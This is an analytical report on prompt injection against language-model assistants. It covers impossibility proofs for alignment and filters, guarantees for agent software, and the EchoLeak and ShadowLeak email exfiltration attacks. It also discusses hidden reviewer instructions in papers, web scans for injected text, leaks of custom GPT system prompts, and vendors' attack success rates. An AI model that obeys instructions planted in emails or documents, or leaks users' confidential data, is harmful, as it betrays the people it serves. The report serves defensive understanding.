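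If the same filter ran on a service where one message in ten was hostile, the share of correct alarms would be much higher, at about 92%. A hospital therefore cannot use a supplier's figures from a public chatbot or a test set full of attacks to estimate how many of its own alarms will be false. It would need to run the filter on several months of its ordinary post, without blocking anything, and count the letters flagged.

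## Theoretical limits on defence

Only a proof, not testing, could establish that a defence is complete, but several teams have proved that certain kinds of defence cannot be. Their theorems cover safety training, output filters and input filters, and each rests on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

### Safety training that leaves bad behaviour rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. They give every sentence s a score B(s), from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. A model's score after a prompt is the average of B over the sentences it might write next. They then split the model's probability distribution over texts, P, into a bad part and a good part:

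P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Wolf and colleagues assume that α is above zero and that the average score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two parts stay distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence in a text drawn from P₋ raises log(P₋/P₊) by more than β on average, however long the text already is.

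Under these assumptions, they prove that for any ε > 0 some prompt pushes the model's score below γ + ε, and that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The main step of the proof is an application of conditional probability. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues from the bad part are

(α / (1 − α)) × (P₋(s) / P₊(s))

For texts of n sentences drawn from P₋, log(P₋/P₊) averages more than βn. At least one such text must therefore have a value above βn, which means it multiplies the odds of P₋ over P₊ by more than e^(βn).

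The team estimated from experiments on Llama models that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 18, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. If β is 5 and each sentence multiplies the odds by exactly e⁵, that weight rises to about 5% after three sentences, 88% after four and 99.9% after five, which would fit easily into a referral letter. Training that made the bad part 1,000 times rarer would add only log(1,000)/5, or about 1.4, to the number of sentences needed.

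Other safeguards also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the software generates 100 answers and returns the best-behaved one, the bound on that length grows by log(100)/5, or about one sentence. A protective system prompt raises the bound in proportion to its own length. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B, the default system prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the two parts stay distinguishable and the bad part stays bad. Describing the model as a mixture adds no restriction by itself, since any distribution can be split in two. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so the team trained a copy of Llama to behave badly and generated prompts with it. These prompts worked about as quickly as the theory predicted. An attacker who cannot train a similar copy may have much more difficulty finding such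 prompts.

### Filters that see only the output

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* whether a filter can judge the meaning of a model's output. They define a filter as a function f that returns a text x unchanged if x belongs to the set A of allowed texts, and otherwise returns an allowed replacement, such as a refusal.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No filter can therefore recognise every harmful program that a model might write. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, so they add a result for outputs of limited length.

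Their starting point is that encrypting a forbidden text doesn't make it acceptable if the reader can decrypt it. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts of up to n tokens. Suppose the model can apply any reversible transformation the user requests, and the filter does not know which transformations the user can undo. Then

A = ∅ or A = Σⁿ

In other words, the filter must forbid everything or allow everything. The proof is by contradiction. If A contained some texts but not all, one could pair allowed texts with forbidden ones and define a transformation g that turns each text into its partner. Any allowed output x in a pair might then be a forbidden text y in disguise, with x = g(y). Since the user may be able to undo g and recover y, the filter would have to forbid x, which contradicts the assumption that x is allowed.

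The assumption that the model can apply any transformation is very strong. Glukhov and colleagues accept that models make mistakes, but expect code-execution tools to help. The pairing in the proof is also unrealistic, because an attacker who already had a codebook of forbidden texts would hardly need the model. Real attackers would use a general-purpose disguise, which often produces gibberish. A filter could block this gibberish, but it would also refuse some legitimate requests.

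The theorem also covers only filters that judge the output alone. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the output, so the theorem does not apply to it. Such a filter can still miss a user who collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend access control, which limits what untrusted users and texts can reach.

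### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter on incoming prompts. They assume the filter runs much faster than the model, since a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. The filter must accept ordinary prompts, which a generator G produces in wide variety.

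For any such G and any model M, they prove that there are a model M′ and an adversarial generator G′ with these properties:

- M′ behaves exactly like M on nearly all prompts from G.
- For any harmful request m in a given set, G′ writes a prompt that makes M′ respond almost exactly as M would respond to m.
- No fast filter F can reliably distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

In symbols, the last property is

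|Pr[F accepts a prompt from G] − Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′(m)]| ≤ λ^(−c)

where c is a positive constant and λ is a security parameter that the designer can increase. "Fast" means that F takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where M′ takes roughly t steps per token and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. Solving it means computing r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in sequence. In a toy example with n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings mod 77 give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly.

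G′ encrypts the harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. The result looks random, so G′ can use it in place of the random choices that decide the wording of an ordinary prompt. M′ recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and reads the request, but the filter does not have enough time to do the same.

The theorem assumes a model built to look for hidden messages, in addition to the puzzle and the weaker filter. It rules out a fast filter that protects every possible model, but a filter might still protect the particular model a hospital uses. Ball and colleagues admit that their model, M′, may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as when attackers took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The theorem matters most to a buyer who cannot inspect the model and does not trust its developer.

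Ball and colleagues also prove a version for output filters. It holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but it assumes that neither can consult the standard that determines whether an output is harmful. They conclude that safety needs access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe has that access, so these theorems do not apply to it.

### Lower success rates, higher costs and less damage

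*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that software for rewriting prompts before they reach the model cannot make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. If a series of safe prompts approaches the boundary with unsafe ones, the software leaves each prompt in the series unchanged, so it must also leave the prompt on the boundary unchanged. The proof does not cover filters that refuse prompts, because refusal is an abrupt change. It also treats prompts as points in a continuous space, and the unsafe points it finds may not correspond to any text that someone could type.

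These results still allow a defence to lower the attack success rate. If a filter cuts the rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts falls from 63% to just under 10%. Defenders can also make successful prompts harder to find, because a proof that such a prompt exists does not give the attacker an efficient way to find it.

Limiting what a deceived model can do is the most promising option for the hospital, because researchers can prove things about the surrounding software without understanding the model.

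### Guarantees for the software around the model

The traditional standard for such proofs is noninterference, which roughly means that untrusted input cannot affect trusted results, or that secret input cannot affect public ones. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proves that the whole language satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. A computer has checked the proof, and the verified program is the one that calls the model. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

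Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers noninterference too strong a requirement, because a useful agent has to let outside content influence what it does. The hospital's assistant, for example, cannot summarise a letter unless the letter affects the summary. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitoring software, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leaks that the imaginary one lacks.

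Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it first reads untrusted content, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. The theorem covers runs that end, and further conditions extend it to runs that never end. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys an injection. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves a similar theorem for integrity and robustness if the list of withdrawn tools includes every tool an injected instruction could call.

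Once the hospital assistant opened a letter, it would lose its tools for sending messages and opening other records. A clinician would then have to send the summary to the family doctor. CaMeL avoids this inconvenience but requires more detailed policies.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to test each proposed action against safety rules that people have written. If the action conflicts with the rules, the system halts. The paper proves that no sequence of actions can break the written rules, as long as the model cannot alter the solver or the solver's information about the system. The proof would still be valid if people forgot to write a rule, but the system could still do harm.

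As with CaMeL, the guarantees for withdrawn tools and rule-checked actions say nothing about whether a summary is accurate.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the user's text. If the command is to find a patient by surname, the database treats anything the user types only as a surname to search for. Willison (2025) considers this protection 100% effective when programmers apply it correctly.

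*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SQL's grammar separates commands from data, but the ordinary language in a model's prompt has no such grammar. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that no mechanism inside a model can guarantee this separation if instructions and data share an internal representation. The proof assumes that changes to the input can affect the model's behaviour, which is true of any useful model. It would not cover a design that represented instructions and data separately.

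*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, starts from the same difference. It argues that a model only predicts the next token, so current defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. It concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

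David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always be confusable. He therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid language models where they can't accept the remaining risk. He also recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Dongol's theorem supports a strict version of this rule.

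Published disagreement with the NCSC is mild. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* still places prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, as the StruQ team did, because both mix control and data in one channel. But it agrees with the NCSC that the separation between control and data has to be enforced outside the model.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) is more optimistic about the confused deputy problem. It accepts that no amount of reasoning by the model can solve it, but argues that the traditional fix still works for tools. For example, in a system that several clinics share, the tool for opening records would have no field for the model to name a clinic. Ordinary software would supply the clinic from the user's login, so a hostile letter could not make the assistant open another clinic's records.

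The two positions are compatible because the software can make a particular kind of harm impossible even if the model can still be confused. The SQL comparison is useful if it leads a supplier to set the permitted actions before the model reads the letter, but misleading if it leads the supplier to expect a repair inside the model.

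## Attacks and defences in deployed systems

The best-documented prompt injection flaw in a commercial product is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how it worked in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve that email together with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential information into a web request that the outsider could read. The employee did not have to click on anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

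A hostile referral letter would reach the hospital's assistant in the same way. Microsoft had given Copilot more protection than many products have, with a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on links in the answers and a list of approved sites from which the interface could load content. The researchers bypassed all three, one at a time.

Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to Reddy and Gujral, later changes to Copilot strip certain links and images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict outside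 communication. These changes block ways for data to leave but do not stop the model from following instructions in an email, so they fit the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to limit the damage.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The flaw was serious and existed in a deployed product for at least four months, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against its customers.

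A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail and web browsing. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. It adds that a victim might never find out, because the agent ran on the provider's servers and the stolen data did not pass through the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software.

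This makes a lack of known victims less reassuring. A hospital that used such an agent could search its network records after a theft and find nothing. Attackers also have no reason to publish their successes, so public cases come disproportionately from researchers who report flaws. These cases show which attacks are possible in real products, but not how often attacks succeed.

### Hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts

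In June 2025, hidden instructions were discovered in several arXiv preprints, including some papers that leading conferences had accepted. Some authors had added white text on a white background telling any language model that reviewed the paper to be positive. These authors hoped to gain from the hidden text, unlike the researchers who demonstrated EchoLeak.

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested one of these instructions on two papers that the AI conference ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each paper and score it from 1 to 10, five times with the hidden text and five times without. With the hidden text, one paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 and the other's stayed at 8. The model listed weaknesses in every review, although the hidden text told it not to. The test gives no sign that this instruction worked, but it could have missed a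 modest effect because it covered only two papers, and both scored high even without the hidden text.

The team then wrote stronger instructions and tested them on 26 rejected papers. The new instructions generally succeeded with two OpenAI models, while results with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude depended more on how much the attacker knew about the model. The first instruction's failure is therefore weak evidence of what a more skilled author could do.

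Nobody can easily tell whether hidden text has changed a decision on a real paper, because reviewers who secretly relied on a model have good reason not to say so. NeurIPS and CVPR banned reviewers from giving submissions to a language model in 2025, while ICLR and AAAI brought models into parts of the review process. A ban protects authors' confidentiality if reviewers obey it, but hidden text can still influence the reviews of those who break it.

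Some authors may also have an honest motive for putting instructions to a model in their papers. Collu and colleagues describe instructions that make a model refuse to write the review, or leave a mark in it so that the author can prove the reviewer used a model. Such text still counts as prompt injection. Website owners use it in the same way, which makes attacks on the web harder to count.

### How common injected instructions are on the web

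In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers then checked the matches, partly by hand and partly by grouping similar ones.

Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were instructions meant for a machine. Most of the others were harmless uses of the phrases, such as in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would load such a page roughly every four months. Real agents do not choose pages at random, so this is only a rough guide.

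The team's larger total of 15,387 instances includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The team searched these specifically for injections, so there is no total to divide these cases by, and they should not count towards the rate. They still help show what the instructions are for. The categories in the table overlap because one instruction can have several purposes.

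| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Fewer than one instance in 1,000 was an attempt to steal data. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites, and only 2% came from visitors' comments. Many operators apparently wanted to keep automated programs from copying their pages. The closest parallel to the hidden text in manuscripts is a group of 48 instructions that promote a job candidate to hiring software.

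Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats. Models obeyed in at most 8% of trials, and smaller models given the page as plain text obeyed most often. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The hospital's assistant also writes summaries, so if its software reduces every letter to plain text, it may discard cues that would help the model tell the letter's main text from an odd addition.

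The count and the success rate may both be too low, because the search used a list of known phrases. Such a list finds crude instructions but misses those written in ordinary prose, which are probably more effective. The team reports that 99% of the instructions directly told the model to abandon its task, but this is partly a result of the search, because many of the listed phrases were of this kind.

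Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for instructions aimed at AI systems. It searched for typical phrases, then had its Gemini model judge the intent and people check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data and several tried to delete a user's files, but the methods were simple. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published techniques on a large scale.

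The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The trend may well be upwards, but the scan found injections on one page in 124,000, and most were not malicious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers the scan and a parallel report from the security company Forcepoint, is therefore too dramatic when it describes the open web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents.

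Neither scan covers email, private documents or pages behind a login, and Google notes that Common Crawl also lacks most social media. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both began with an email. An attacker who wants one hospital's records would have little use for a public web page and would write to the hospital instead. The hospital therefore cannot use these rates to estimate how many of the letters it receives are hostile.

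### An audit of custom GPTs

OpenAI lets users build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by adding their own instructions, files and tools. About three million exist. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested attacks that an ordinary user could carry out on popular GPTs in OpenAI's store.

They first tried to extract the hidden instructions and succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. They then tried to extract the custom tools and uploaded files of top GPTs, and obtained the contents every time. An earlier study they cite followed the 10,000 most popular GPTs for five months and found nearly 90% of the system prompts exposed. The two studies may have measured success differently, but both percentages are high enough that anyone who builds a GPT should assume its users can read whatever the builder puts into it. A hospital, for example,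 could safely upload its public visiting hours but not a list of patients.

Wu and colleagues also tried to make GPTs misuse their tools by placing hostile text in the conversation, on an outside web page or in the GPT's own files. The files matter because a builder may collect them from other people, and the GPT can retrieve a hostile one in many later conversations.

The team wrote protective instructions for builders to add to their prompts. They could not edit other people's GPTs, so they rebuilt some from the leaked information, added the new text and repeated their attacks. They found the protection effective, but tested it only with fixed attacks. Schulhoff and colleagues' verdict on prompt-only defences is a reason to expect worse results once attackers adapt. A builder loses little by adding such text, but should still keep confidential files out of the GPT.

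### Developers' figures for 2026 models

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Each rate depends on the attacks used, the number of attempts and whether the developer's extra safeguards were on.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
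| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, safeguards off | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, safeguards on | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
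| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's system card. They are a useful check on calculations that treat attempts as independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, so attacks must have succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and failed every time in others. For a hospital, which kind of scenario its assistant resembles matters more than the average.

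In a restricted coding environment, the same model, without safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attacker built with a tool from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks. A stronger attacker or a less restricted environment is at least as likely to explain the difference as a decline in the newer model's resistance.

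Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did best on a benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates within 15 attempts were 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The test is more credible because two government bodies helped develop it than it would be if Anthropic had written it alone.

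OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a Gray Swan test, but with a different set of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both sets and scored 20.0% on one and 27.0% on the other. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore cannot be ranked directly, although the gap is wide enough that Opus 5 is probably ahead. OpenAI says the Astra version in this test had its safeguards enabled but does not say the same of Sol, so part of Astra's improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

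OpenAI's internal test showed a larger improvement. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. Failures therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, whereas the attack success rate in Gray Swan's test fell by a factor of about three. The two tests measure different things, since the internal one averages over single queries and Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts. But OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra against injections and in the internal test. A model usually does better against the kind of attacker it was trained against, so Gray Swan's figure is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

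OpenAI reports 99.99% resistance to direct attacks. The previous generation also resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content, which are the main kind the hospital faces.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most striking result, that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb for runs without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (3/129), even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers do. The result is an advance, but 129 scenarios are not enough to support the headline.

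The meaning of a low attack success rate can depend on its denominator. For an earlier version of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. A share of 1% could mean that the attacker succeeded once in every environment, or 100 times in one environment out of 100 and never in the others. The first would be much worse for users, because the attacker would eventually succeed in every environment.

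Developers also decide which tests to keep. Anthropic replaced an older benchmark because its models had almost reached the maximum score, and OpenAI dropped two of its tests for the same reason. Both decisions are defensible, since a test that every model passes is of little use, but they leave outsiders without a continuous series of results. Developers also choose which product to test and how to configure it. A hospital that uses a model through another company's software may not get the safeguards that were active in the published test, and it cannot rebuild those safeguards if the developer keeps the design secret.

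None of these percentages covers the hospital's most difficult case, an injection that makes the assistant leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary. Gray Swan's test for OpenAI counted harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system and moving money without permission. Leaving out the allergy would involve no such action.

### What developers and standards bodies say about a fix

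OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advises people who use AI browsers to give an agent specific instructions and avoid giving it broad access. This is again the principle of least privilege, but here the user is responsible for applying it. A clinician who asks an agent to summarise one named letter gives an attacker fewer opportunities than one who asks it to deal with the inbox.

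Following this advice makes an agent less useful, because much of its appeal is that it can handle a vague request. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that an agent compromised by prompt injection could extract emails, steal personal data or reach passwords. Users who keep an agent away from their email and passwords lose some of the convenience they installed it for.

Anthropic's position is close to OpenAI's, although its figures are better. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* covers a test in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time, and describes the result as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. The test predates Opus 5, but the same reasoning applies to a success rate of 2% within 15 attempts when millions of people use a product.

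Reddy and Gujral report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described indirect injection as "generative AI's greatest security flaw". According to Khodayari and colleagues, OWASP advises developers to treat outside content as untrusted and filter it for known patterns. EchoLeak shows that filtering is weak on its own, because Copilot already had a filter for injections.

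Microsoft makes the strongest claim for a fix, which lies in the software around the model. PYMNTS reports that the company uses protective system prompts, marking of untrusted text, detection, and FIDES, a design that controls where information may flow and is meant to prevent indirect injection deterministically. FIDES is the same kind of design as CaMeL, so it also depends on correctly written rules and would not detect an allergy missing from a summary.
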